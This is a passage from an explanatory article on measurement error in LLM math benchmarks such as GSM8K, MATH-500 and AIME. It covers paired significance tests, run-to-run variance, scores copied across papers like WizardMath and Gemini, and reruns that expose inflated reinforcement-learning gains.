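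The variance is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of about 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same template. With ten variants per template and Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the factor is 7.7, so 100 such questions contain about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Translations have the same effect. On MGSM, a set of translated GSM8K questions, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when counting every translation as a new question and 1.62 points when allowing for the correlation between translations of the same question.

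### Comparing two models on the same questions

The gap of 2.3 points is too strict when both models answered the same questions and the evaluator has their individual results. A draw with many easy questions raises both scores, so much of that luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. In Miller's notation, the variance of the gap is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B) = \frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}$$

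The covariance is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same questions, and the variance shrinks as their results agree more.

For right-or-wrong answers, the usual method is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one model solved. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through an example with 20 tasks. Both methods solve seven, the new method alone solves eight, the old one alone solves one, and neither solves the other four. If the methods were equally good, each of the nine tasks that only one method solved would be like a coin toss. Nine tosses split 8 to 1 or more unevenly in 20 of 512 possible outcomes, or 3.9%, so the difference is just significant at the 5% level.

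With larger counts, a formula replaces the coin tosses. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the common version, in which b and c are the numbers of questions that only the first model and only the second model got right:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that on GSM8K, model A solves 1,200 questions and model B solves 1,180, a gap of 1.5 points. The two scores alone can't establish a difference, but the individual results might:

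| | Errors overlap | Errors almost unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve | 1,150 | 1,070 |
| Only A solves | 50 | 130 |
| Only B solves | 30 | 110 |
| Neither solves | 89 | 9 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.68 points | 1.17 points |
| McNemar's χ² | 4.51 | 1.50 |

The scores are identical in both cases, but the gap is significant only in the first. When the errors are almost unrelated, pairing gives nearly the same standard error as the 1.16 points from the independent calculation.

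To find out how much pairing usually helps, Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, a gap is significant if it is at least about 1.6 points on GSM8K at 90% accuracy, 1.4 on full MATH at 50%, or 2.6 on MATH-500 at 90%. Readers can use it to judge a published gap without the results for each question, provided both models answered the same questions.

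Llama-3.1-8B's results on GSM8K fit the rule well. The model missed 92 questions only when the prompt had no worked examples, and 91 only when the prompt included them. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is 1.03 points, compared with 0.95 for either score alone.

With one answer per question, a lead of five questions or fewer is never significant in this test, however much the models' errors overlap. The best case for the leading model is that it solves every question the other one solves and a few more. With five extra questions, the coin-toss calculation gives 6.25%, just over the threshold, and with six it gives 3.1%. Six questions are 0.45 points on GSM8K and 1.2 points on MATH-500. Only two questions separated the first and third models in the Vals AI ranking of January 2026, and for a lead of two the calculation gives 50% even in the best case.

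Averaging several answers per question can reveal smaller gaps. McNemar's test doesn't apply to averages, so the evaluator takes the difference between the two models' averages on each question and calculates the standard error from the spread of those differences. On MATH-500, Wang found that the questions typically contribute less than half as much as the answers to the standard error of a gap. If the questions contribute exactly half as much as the answers, averaging away all the randomness in the answers would lower the gap needed at 90% from 2.6 points to about 1.2.

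A gap that fails these tests doesn't show that two models are equally good. If the true gap is exactly at the threshold, about half of all experiments will miss it. For experiments to detect it 80% of the time, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide, which is 2.3 points for GSM8K with pairing. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point gap this reliably takes 969 questions. GSM8K and the full MATH test set have more than that, but MATH-500 has only about half that number.

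### How much scores vary between runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models with 20 random seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. That range applies mainly to the two small tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Even there, the upper figure is doubtful, because the standard deviation of a score on AIME's 30 questions can't exceed 9.1 points if the answers are independent. The 15 points may be the difference between the best and worst runs.

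Their later results, which give a mean and standard deviation for each model, show that scores vary more between seeds on AIME 2024 than on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, with ten seeds, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and OpenR1, a larger model, averaged 48.3% with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. On MATH-500, with three seeds, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 84.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The standard deviation on MATH-500 was below one point for 18 of the 32 models.

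The standard deviation of 0.3 points would make a misleading error bar. Three runs are too few to measure the spread well, and the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.9 points. The 0.3 also leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of questions. The formula for a single run includes both sources of chance and gives a standard error of 1.6 points.

Two models varied far more on MATH-500, with standard deviations of 5.5 points for the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B base model and 6.5 points for the SimpleRL-Zoo version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Independent answers to 500 questions can't produce a standard deviation above 2.2 points, and an estimate from three runs is unlikely to exceed that limit by so much. Something must have affected many answers in the same run. Perhaps each seed gave every question the same sequence of random draws, which could lead a model to start most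 answers in a good or bad format, but the paper doesn't investigate this. Run-to-run variation alone therefore makes the base model's average of 51.7% uncertain by about three points, which matters when it serves as the baseline for a training method.

Evaluators have less control over models that run on a company's servers. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models through APIs, running each model 30 times on six benchmarks. Most providers offered no way to set a seed, and even when one is available, it doesn't guarantee the same answer.

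On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, o4-mini beat its nearest rival, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 88% of head-to-head runs. Someone who ran each model once would therefore have had about a one-in-eight chance of not seeing o4-mini ahead. The standard deviation between runs was at least 4 points for ten combinations of model and benchmark.

Potatmitis and colleagues didn't test GSM8K or MATH, and their figures don't carry over directly. Their tests had only 50 to 109 questions, and with 100 questions ordinary sampling can produce a standard deviation of 4 points. The same randomness per answer would give a standard deviation of about 1.1 points on GSM8K. They also tried temperature 0 with several multi-step prompting methods on GPT-4.1 Nano, and the scores varied about as much as at 0.7. Lowering the temperature may therefore do little to make a hosted model's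 results repeatable.

### Differences that more data cannot remove

Error bars describe what would happen if someone repeated the same test with new questions or new answers. A comparison between two papers has another component:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{gap between models} + \text{gap between protocols} + \text{random error}$$

More questions and more seeds reduce only the random error. In an extreme case, Pape and colleagues found a 16.6-point gap on GSM8K between two engines running the same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each engine gave the same score with all 12 seeds, and the gap is more than nine times its standard error, so any significance test would correctly rule out chance. But because both engines ran the same model, the gap isn't evidence that one model is better than another.

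A larger test can make this mistake more likely. Suppose two equally good models would score around 90% on MATH, but one paper's grader adds two points to its model's score. If the scores are treated as independent, the difference would appear significant about 18% of the time on MATH-500 and more than 90% of the time on the full test set of 5,000 questions, because the larger test narrows the error bars without removing the grader's two extra points.

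Evaluators can measure part of this effect by varying the protocol. Wang notes that prompt format and answer extraction can count as further sources of noise if the evaluator changes them between runs. For example, testing both models with several prompts shows how much the gap depends on the wording. The resulting error bar covers only the choices the evaluator varied, and a reader who has only one published score from each of two papers can't vary any of them.

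## Tables that mix open and closed models

Researchers can download an open model and test it under their own protocol, but a closed model runs only on its developer's servers, so they often copy the developer's published score instead. The resulting table has one label for scores that were measured in different ways. For example, the scores in the main results table for the WizardMath models are labeled as coming from a single greedy answer with written reasoning, but at least one came from a vote among 32 answers, another from a 500-question subset, and a third from a model that wrote no reasoning.

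### Tracing the WizardMath scores

*WizardMath* (2023) introduced a family of open models fine-tuned for mathematics. The main table in the revised paper lists 16 proprietary models above several dozen open ones. Its caption gives the measure as CoT pass@1 without Python tools. According to the paper, all scores are for greedy decoding to make the comparison fair.

The researchers can't have run every model that way. Google never offered Minerva to the public, for example. The table gives no source for the closed models' scores, but readers can trace many of them because the same numbers appear elsewhere. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a report from Meta, gives the same GSM8K and MATH scores, to the decimal place, for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Eight such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

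Other numbers match OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), Google's *Gemini* (2023) and the posts in which OpenAI announced o1 and o1-mini. GPT-4o's MATH score also appears in *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public evaluation library. The MATH score for GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, is the one that Hendrycks and colleagues published with the benchmark. These are the settings behind eight of the scores:

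| Model and score | Worked examples | Answers per question | Questions | Who ran it | Greedy CoT pass@1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, GSM8K 86.5% | Not stated | 32, with a vote | GSM8K | Google | No |
| o1, MATH 94.8% | None | Probably several, averaged | MATH-500 | OpenAI | Almost certainly not |
| GPT-2 XL, MATH 6.9% | None | One, by beam search | Full MATH | Hendrycks and colleagues | No |
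| GPT-4, GSM8K 92.0% | Five | Not stated | GSM8K | OpenAI | CoT yes, greedy unknown |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K 57.1% | Five | Not stated | GSM8K | OpenAI | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, MATH 76.6% | None | Not stated | Full MATH | OpenAI | CoT yes, greedy unknown |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GSM8K 96.4% | None | Not stated | GSM8K | Probably Anthropic | Unknown |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K 84.5% | Eight | Not stated | GSM8K | Meta | Probably |

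In Google's table, Gemini Pro's 86.5% on GSM8K has the label "Maj1@32", which means a majority vote among 32 samples. Its 32.6% on MATH has the label "4-shot", with no mention of a vote, so the two scores in WizardMath's Gemini Pro row don't measure the same thing.

OpenAI's announcement of o1-mini (2024) lists o1's score of 94.8% under "MATH-500", with a zero-shot CoT prompt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published the same day, reports the same score as pass@1 on "MATH" and explains that o1 ran at its maximum compute setting. Someone who copied the score from that post's results table would have had no reason to think that it came from a subset of MATH.

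OpenAI probably did not use one greedy answer per question. A single run on 500 questions can produce only multiples of 0.2%. The 94.8% for o1 would be 474 correct answers, but the same row gives 85.5% for o1-preview and 60.3% for GPT-4o, which would be 427.5 and 301.5. Those two scores must be averages over repeated answers, and the o1 score probably is too.

The score for GPT-2 XL, an open model, fits the pass@1 label least well because it comes from the answer-only test in the original MATH paper.

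GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K using written reasoning. The score came from the base model, which had already seen some of the GSM8K training questions. Of 1,000 test examples that OpenAI checked against the training data, about 1% overlapped. In the table that reports this score, GPT-4's result is labeled "5-shot chain-of-thought" and GPT-3.5's is labeled "5-shot". The caption's reference to chain-of-thought prompting is general, so it is unclear whether GPT-3.5 also wrote out its reasoning.

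Meta's table labels its GSM8K row "8-shot, CoT", but a symbol beside Claude's 96.4% marks that score as zero-shot. Meta probably took it from Anthropic. GPT-4o's GSM8K score has no such symbol, but its MATH score matches OpenAI's own, so Meta may have run the GSM8K test and OpenAI the MATH test.

Llama 3.1 8B's score is the easiest to check because the model's weights are public. Meta reported 84.5%, and Pape and colleagues later measured 84.23% with greedy decoding on their reference software. Researchers outside OpenAI and Google can't check the o1 or Gemini Pro scores as directly.

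### How the mismatches affect the paper's claims

The largest WizardMath model scored 92.8% on GSM8K, 6.3 points above Gemini Pro's 86.5%, which came from a vote over several answers. Voting usually raises a score, so Gemini Pro's accuracy with a single answer was probably lower, and the true gap was probably wider.

*WizardMath* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model built on Qwen2.5-Math surpassed GPT-4o on MATH, by 77.8% to 76.6%. This 1.2-point gap is not statistically significant, since two separately measured scores at this level need to differ by about 1.7 points. GPT-4o's score is also uncertain by far more than its sampling error, since OpenAI published 60.3% for GPT-4o when it announced o1. Picking 500 questions at random would hardly ever move a score by 16 points, so the prompt, the grader or the version of GPT-4o must have differed.

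The lower figure also changes how large o1's improvement appears. o1 leads GPT-4o by 18.2 points in the WizardMath table and by 34.5 points in OpenAI's own comparison.

The paper also claims that its version of GPT-2 XL outperforms GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, by 58.9% to 57.1%. The comparison uses the lowest of several available GPT-3.5 scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later model in the same series, is listed at 81.6% a few rows further up the table.

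"GPT-4 (original version)" and "GPT-4-0314" have separate rows, although 0314 stands for March 14, 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Their MATH scores are 42.5% and 52.6%. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's report contain no MATH score, so the 42.5% probably comes from Microsoft's early experiments with GPT-4. *GPT-Fathom* (2023), a study that retested OpenAI and Llama models, used both sources for official scores. The largest WizardMath model scores 58.6% on MATH, higher than either GPT-4 row. On GSM8K, it is 0.8 points ahead of one row and 1.9 points behind the other, so the abstract's claim that it outperforms an early GPT-4 holds there against only one of them.

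Copying scores by hand also introduces mistakes. The table in *WizardMath* gives Claude 2 a GSM8K score of 85.2%, while *Gemini* lists it at 88.0%. When Anthropic announced Claude 2, it reported 88.0% for the new model and 85.2% for its predecessor, so the *WizardMath* table almost certainly has the older model's score. The paper's text also compares a WizardMath model with Baichuan 3 at 87.6%, but the table gives that score to GLM-4, one row below.

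### Google's comparison of Gemini with GPT-4

The Gemini report, which Google published when it launched Gemini in December 2023, compares open and closed models in one table. The largest Gemini model, Ultra, beat GPT-4 on most of the text benchmarks. On GSM8K, Ultra scored 94.4% and GPT-4 scored 92.0%.

Gemini Ultra's 94.4% on GSM8K came from a vote among 32 answers, while GPT-4's 92.0% came from OpenAI's report, which mentions no vote. *Gemini* still calls the 92% the previous best "with the same prompting technique", right after explaining that Ultra used chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency, another name for the vote. The vote alone could account for Ultra's 2.4-point lead, but the table gives no single-answer score for Ultra.

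Google's table also labels GPT-4's result "SFT & 5-shot CoT", where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. However, OpenAI had said that it added the GSM8K training questions during pretraining.

Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 were tested under more similar conditions on MATH, because Google ran GPT-4 through OpenAI's API in November 2023 and gave each model four worked examples. Ultra scored 53.2% and GPT-4 scored 52.9%. This 0.3-point difference is about 15 of the 5,000 questions, and a difference would have to be 1.4 points to be significant even if both models' results for every question were available. The same table cell also gives an earlier outside measurement of 50.3% for GPT-4, which would put Ultra 2.9 points ahead.

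The protocol's effect is clearest on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Google tested Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 with a method that samples 32 chains of thought and accepts the most common answer if enough of them agree, and otherwise uses the model's greedy answer without reasoning. Ultra scored 90.04% and GPT-4 scored 87.29%. With an ordinary five-example prompt, GPT-4 was ahead, at 86.4% to Ultra's 83.7%. Google reported both results but used the 90.04% for its headline claim that Gemini was the first model to reach human-expert level on MMLU.

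Google printed the method under most of the scores in its table. The GSM8K row shows that Claude 2 was given no worked examples, PaLM 2 five and Grok 1 eight. Later tables copied the scores without these notes.

### Why closed models resist a common protocol

Outsiders could test open and closed models in nearly the same way in late 2023, before reasoning models made this harder. On GSM8K, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) gave every model the same prompt with eight worked examples, set the temperature to 0, and took the last number in each response as the answer.

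Greedy decoding is often unavailable for closed models. When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its API fixed the temperature at 1, so outside researchers couldn't test either model with the greedy decoding that the WizardMath label describes. OpenAI hadn't released the full o1 model when it published the model's 94.8% score. Researchers often can't fix a seed instead, because most of the providers that Potatmitis and colleagues tested didn't let users set one.

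The prompt can't always be the same either. OpenAI's GPT-4 models accept a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message, and *simple-evals* gives them "You are a helpful assistant." According to the library's notes, the o-series models, such as o1 and o3, don't support one, so even OpenAI's own table uses two kinds of prompt. With any closed model, the developer's servers also add the chat template, and outsiders can't inspect the exact text the model receives.

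OpenAI also hides o1's chain of thought and shows users a summary written by the model, citing user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons. When an answer is wrong, an evaluator can't read the reasoning to see whether the model made a mathematical error or found the right answer and then misreported it. With an open model, evaluators usually discover that a grader or a length limit is at fault by reading the responses marked wrong.

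Closed reasoning models also have settings for how long they reason, so one model can have several scores. On MATH-500, *simple-evals* lists o3-mini at 95.8% with low effort, 97.3% with medium and 97.9% with high. A table that lists "o3-mini" at 97.9% gives the highest of these scores without naming the effort setting.

Models can change while keeping the same name. OpenAI lists GPT-4o's MATH score as 76.6% for the May 2024 version, 75.9% for August and 68.5% for November. OpenAI switched from the full test set to MATH-500 for models from o1 onward, and it is unclear from its note which set it used for the November version, but using the 500-question subset would rarely change a score by more than about four points. Scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro range from 58.5% in OpenAI's list to 86.5% in the WizardMath table, which used version 002. Much of that range probably reflects real improvement between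 versions, but readers couldn't tell which version was tested from a table that gave only the name "Gemini 1.5 Pro".

Developers eventually withdraw old versions of closed models. OpenAI has removed o1-preview and o1-mini from its API and is due to remove o1, according to a later note on its announcement. Nobody outside OpenAI can now retest the 90.0% for o1-mini in the WizardMath table. Anyone who has kept the weights can still run an open model from the same month.

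The public version of a model may differ from the one its developer tested. OpenAI warns in its o1 system card, a report on the model's safety tests, that scores for the production model may vary with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt.

### Why researchers copy scores

In *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023) used a model's published score if one existed and tested the model themselves if not. They said they copied scores because running many models on many benchmarks takes a lot of work and because some models, such as Google's PaLM, were not open to the public.

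A single GSM8K run on a closed model can cost little, which weakens cost as a reason to skip it. In *Chain of Draft* (2025), a study of shorter reasoning, GPT-4o wrote about 205 tokens per GSM8K answer with a chain-of-thought prompt. At that rate, all 1,319 questions would take about 270,000 output tokens, which cost a few dollars at 2024 prices. The cost grows quickly with 16 closed models, several benchmarks, repeated samples and reasoning models that write thousands of tokens per answer. Setting up and checking each test also takes time, and researchers can't test a withdrawn model at any price.

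A better argument for copying scores is that a shared protocol can be unfair. When *GPT-Fathom* tested models on MATH with one prompt, GPT-4 matched its official score, but the Llama models scored below theirs, which the study attributes to their sensitivity to the prompt. A developer has had time to find a prompt that suits its model, while a rival may, by accident or not, use an unsuitable one and report a score that is too low.

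In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta tested rival models where it could and reported the higher of its own result and the published score. This errs in the rivals' favour, which is the safer choice for a company presenting its own model. However, it slightly inflates their scores, since the higher of two noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one, and it leaves the reader unsure which scores Meta measured.

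### When a copied score is good enough

Copied scores can be close to what an independent test would find. *Chain of Draft* reran two of the closed models in the WizardMath table on GSM8K with a chain-of-thought prompt:

| Model | WizardMath table | Rerun, step-by-step reasoning | Rerun, very short notes | Rerun, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 95.4% | 91.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.4% | 95.8% | 91.4% | 64.6% |

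The copied scores are 0.7 and 0.6 points above the reruns, or eight to nine questions, which could easily be chance. Claude leads by a fraction of a point in both columns. These scores are accurate enough to show that both models solve nearly all of GSM8K. But a copied score can mislead badly if the method is missing, as the last column shows. When the models could give only the answer, both scores dropped by more than 30 points and Claude's lead grew from 0.4 points to 11.3.

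Copying scores is therefore easiest to defend when a rough figure is enough for the argument. In *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, GPT-4 led LLaMA-65B, then the strongest open model, by 92.0% to 50.9% on GSM8K. Both scores came from the models' developers, who had good reason to choose settings that worked well, so differences in prompting are unlikely to explain the 41-point gap. But the same table lists Claude 1.3 at 81.8%, which Fu and colleagues measured themselves, just above PaLM 2 at 80.7%, which they copied. That order means very little, because Anthropic's own figure for Claude 1.3 was 3.4 points higher than theirs.

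Using a published score is also easier to justify when the likely error favours the rival model. If a new model beats Gemini Pro's majority-vote score with a single answer, the comparison is cautious because voting usually raises accuracy. A new model that uses voting to beat a rival's zero-shot score has an advantage that the rival lacked. Withdrawn models can't be retested, so a table can reasonably include their published scores as long as the reader can tell where they came from and how the developer measured them.

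Copying a published score is hardest to defend for the baseline that a new method claims to beat, especially if that baseline is an open model. The researchers can run the baseline with the same software, questions and grader they used for their own model.

### Leaderboards and the spread of copied numbers

Fu and colleagues put an asterisk beside each score that they had measured. In their table, 11 of the 16 GSM8K scores and all of the MATH scores have no asterisk, so they came from other papers. They mistakenly credit GPT-4's 42.5% on MATH to OpenAI's report, whose benchmark tables have no MATH score. Still, readers can use the asterisks to see which rows share a protocol, while the WizardMath table has no such marks.

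OpenAI's *simple-evals* also separates the two kinds. It lists rivals' models under "Other Models (Reported)" and gives their prompt as "unknown". In July 2025 OpenAI stopped adding new models to the list.

Copied scores can make a number look better confirmed than it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 71.1% on MATH appears in Meta's report, OpenAI's list, the WizardMath table and CodeSOTA's *MATH* ranking, which credits Anthropic. The four sources probably agree to the decimal place because they all repeat one measurement.

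Papers with Code, a free site owned by Meta, was for years the main place to compare published scores. Researchers and volunteers entered results from papers, and the site ranked them by benchmark. A single MATH ranking could mix scores from greedy answers, voting and answers worked out with Python. Contributors sometimes added the method in brackets after the model's name, but this did not affect the ranking. The site shut down in July 2025, and Hugging Face launched a page of trending papers as a successor.

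Hugging Face avoided mixed protocols on its Open LLM Leaderboard by testing every model itself. It could do this because the leaderboard accepted only open models, so the scores couldn't show how far those models trailed closed ones. A shared protocol also had problems, as the regraded MATH scores showed. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025, a month after the regrading, because its benchmarks were becoming outdated. Epoch AI runs both open and closed models itself on the hardest MATH questions, using the same prompt for all of them.

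Ranking sites and surveys still copy scores from other sources and spread errors in the process. CodeSOTA ranks o1-preview first on MATH with 94.8%, but that was o1's score, and OpenAI reported 85.5% for o1-preview. The page also describes the benchmark as 12,500 problems, although o1 was tested on 500, and ranks the score above GPT-4o's result on the full test set.

*LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models across academic fields, took its scores from two public leaderboards. It reports that GPT-4.5 has the best MATH score, 96.40%. OpenAI lists GPT-4.5 at 87.1% and o1 at 96.4%, so the survey's figure was probably read from the o1 row by mistake. The error adds about nine points to GPT-4.5's score and makes an ordinary result look like the highest.

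### A model report from November 2026

*No Second Run* avoids the problems of closed models in its comparison of base models by including only those whose base versions can be downloaded. This excludes GPT, Claude and the main Gemini models. The seven models compared include the report's own 801-30B-A3B and models from Qwen, Nvidia and Google's open Gemma family. The report's developers could have run all seven on the same software with the same prompts.

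It is less clear whether the developers reran the open models. The passage that presents the scores cites a report for each rival model but doesn't distinguish scores the developers measured from scores they copied. Public weights don't guarantee that a row is a rerun, as GPT-2 XL's row in the WizardMath table shows.

In the report's ranking, 801-30B-A3B comes second with an average of 73.13% over 13 benchmarks, ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning with 73.07%. A change of 0.8 points on one benchmark would be enough to swap them, so using a different prompt or grader for even one of Nemotron's scores could decide which model comes second.

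## What happens when models are rerun under one protocol

When one group reruns many models with the same software and grader, some published gains nearly disappear and others remain. On MATH-500, seven of nine attempts to improve a small DeepSeek reasoning model changed its score by less than two points, while reinforcement learning raised the score of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 12 to 15 points. At least two papers reported baselines about 15 points below another group's rerun, which made their training methods look much more effective. Other published scores closely match independent runs. Researchers still disagree about whether a fair protocol should use the same settings for every model or the settings that suit each model best.

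### The settings behind earlier scores

Hochlehnert and colleagues listed how the developers of 21 open reasoning models had measured their AIME 2024 scores. The developers used seven named evaluation programs between them, and those of four models wrote their own code. These are some of the settings:

| Model | Evaluation software | Temperature | Top-p | Length limit | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
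| R1 distillations, four sizes | Not stated | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| OpenThinker-32B | evalchemy | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |
| s1.1, two sizes | lm-eval-harness | 0 | Not stated | 32,768 | 64 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | verl | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 16 |
| Open-RS, three versions | lighteval | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 32 |
| LIMR | Custom | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero, two sizes | Custom | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |

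The s1.1 entry is odd because 64 answers at temperature 0 would be identical apart from differences caused by rounding. The limits for LIMR and Oat-Zero are short partly because both models come from Qwen2.5-Math and can handle only 4,096 tokens of prompt and answer combined.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran their own tests on A100 GPUs rented from Runpod, a public cloud service, so that anyone could repeat the runs on the same hardware. They had found that across five computing clusters, an Open-RS model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's by up to 6, even after averaging over seeds.

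Every model ran on the same hardware in the LightEval harness with the vLLM engine, and the same LaTeX-aware program extracted and graded the answers. The researchers averaged three runs on MATH-500 and ten on the small AIME and AMC sets. They capped responses at 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for models built on Qwen2.5-Math. Each model used its appropriate chat template and the temperature and top-p that worked best for it, so decoding settings could differ between models.

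### Results on MATH-500

The table shows the average MATH-500 scores from these reruns. The change is measured from the starting model at the top of each group.

| Model | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B** | 84.9% | |
| Open-RS2 | 84.1% | −0.8 |
| Open-RS3 | 84.2% | −0.7 |
| L1-Max | 84.7% | −0.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 85.1% | +0.2 |
| L1-Exact | 86.6% | +1.7 |
| STILL-3 | 86.6% | +1.7 |
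| II-Thought | 86.6% | +1.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 87.8% | +2.9 |
| FastCuRL | 87.9% | +3.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 64.3% | |
| LIMR | 76.5% | +12.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | +12.6 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | +15.1 |
| Qwen's instruction-tuned version | 82.9% | +18.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** | 51.7% | |
| Oat-Zero | 73.5% | +21.8 |
| Qwen's instruction-tuned version | 74.7% | +23.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 64.6% | |
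| Qwen's instruction-tuned version | 77.1% | +12.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 77.9% | +13.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 83.9% | +19.3 |

When two models score around 86% on 500 questions with one run each, their scores typically need to differ by about 3 points for the gap to be significant. Averaging three runs lowers that to roughly 2 points, if the choice of questions contributes half as much to the standard error as the sampled answers do. By that estimate, only DeepScaleR and FastCuRL clearly improved on the 1.5B distillation. Developers trained the two L1 models for a different purpose, to control the length of their answers.

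Hochlehnert and colleagues report that only DeepScaleR, of the nine, made solid gains across benchmarks. They suspect that FastCuRL and II-Thought overfitted to older tests, because their gains on AIME 2024 carried over only partly to AIME 2025. For FastCuRL the evidence is thin, since it gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 on AIME 2025, and with 30 questions in each test, chance could easily produce that difference.

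The distilled model had already learned how to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and had only 15 points left to gain on MATH-500, so its small improvements are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can do for a weaker model. The base models gained far more, although some of that gain may come from learning to finish an answer and format it readably.

From its comparison with Qwen's instruction-tuned models, the paper concludes that instruction tuning usually beats reinforcement learning. The Qwen2.5-Math models don't separate the two methods that clearly, because Qwen's developers used reinforcement learning as the last stage of instruction tuning. The result is better evidence that Qwen's full recipe beat the simpler ones. The paper also says that Open-Reasoner-Zero was an exception and beat the instruction-tuned model on all six benchmarks, but its own results show that Open-Reasoner-Zero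 scored lower on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, with 31.6% against 34.9%.

Supervised fine-tuning on long written solutions worked well. OpenThinker, trained this way from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 88.3% on MATH-500, 11.2 points above its starting model. Its successor, OpenThinker2, did much better on AIME 2024 (53.0% against 30.5%) but worse on MATH-500 (81.6%). Hochlehnert and colleagues blame the choice of training data, but a problem with the format or length of OpenThinker2's answers could also have lowered its MATH-500 score. Checking this would require reading the responses.

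### Two reruns of the same models

A rerun could be wrong too, so it helps when another group repeats it. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested three of the same models on AIME 2024, averaging 32 sampled answers per question:

| Model | Published score | Hochlehnert rerun | Tu rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
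| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |

The two reruns differ from each other by 1.2 to 3.2 points, and every published score is higher than both. The gap is largest for Open-RS3. Its published score of 46.7% equals 14 correct answers out of 30, so it may come from a single run. But a run that good would be about 3.7 standard deviations above the first rerun's average, which is too far for ordinary luck. Different settings, or a choice among many runs or versions of the model, would be more likely.

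### Baselines that were too low

A training method can also seem more effective than it is when a paper reports too low a score for the untrained model. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a critique of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developer's official score or with the reruns by Hochlehnert and colleagues, but didn't rerun any models themselves. Most of the papers had reported a much lower score for the untrained model. In quite a few cases, even the trained model's score was below the official or rerun score for the untrained one. Prabhu worked on both the critique and the reruns, so they are not independent.

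Two of the seven papers drew attention because they reported large gains from almost no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. The table sets their MATH-500 results against the rerun baselines:

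| Training | Published baseline | Rerun baseline | After training | Published gain | Gain over rerun baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct rewards | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| 7B, random rewards | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| 1.5B, one example | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The critique's main weakness is that the last column mixes two protocols. If the rerun setup added 15 points to every model, the trained models would rise too, and the published gains would be right. The only direct test is to run both versions of each model under one protocol, which the critics said they couldn't do because the papers had not released their trained weights.

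The other reruns suggest that the trained models would not have risen by 15 points. An extra 15 points would put the 7B model trained with correct rewards at about 93%. The three models that other groups trained from the same base with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4% in the reruns, close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues reported. The 1.5B model's 73.6% after training on one example is almost the same as Oat-Zero's 73.5% in the reruns. Scores seem to carry over between protocols fairly well for trained models but not for base models. Fan measured only 9.4% for the same 1.5B model, untrained, with greedy decoding.

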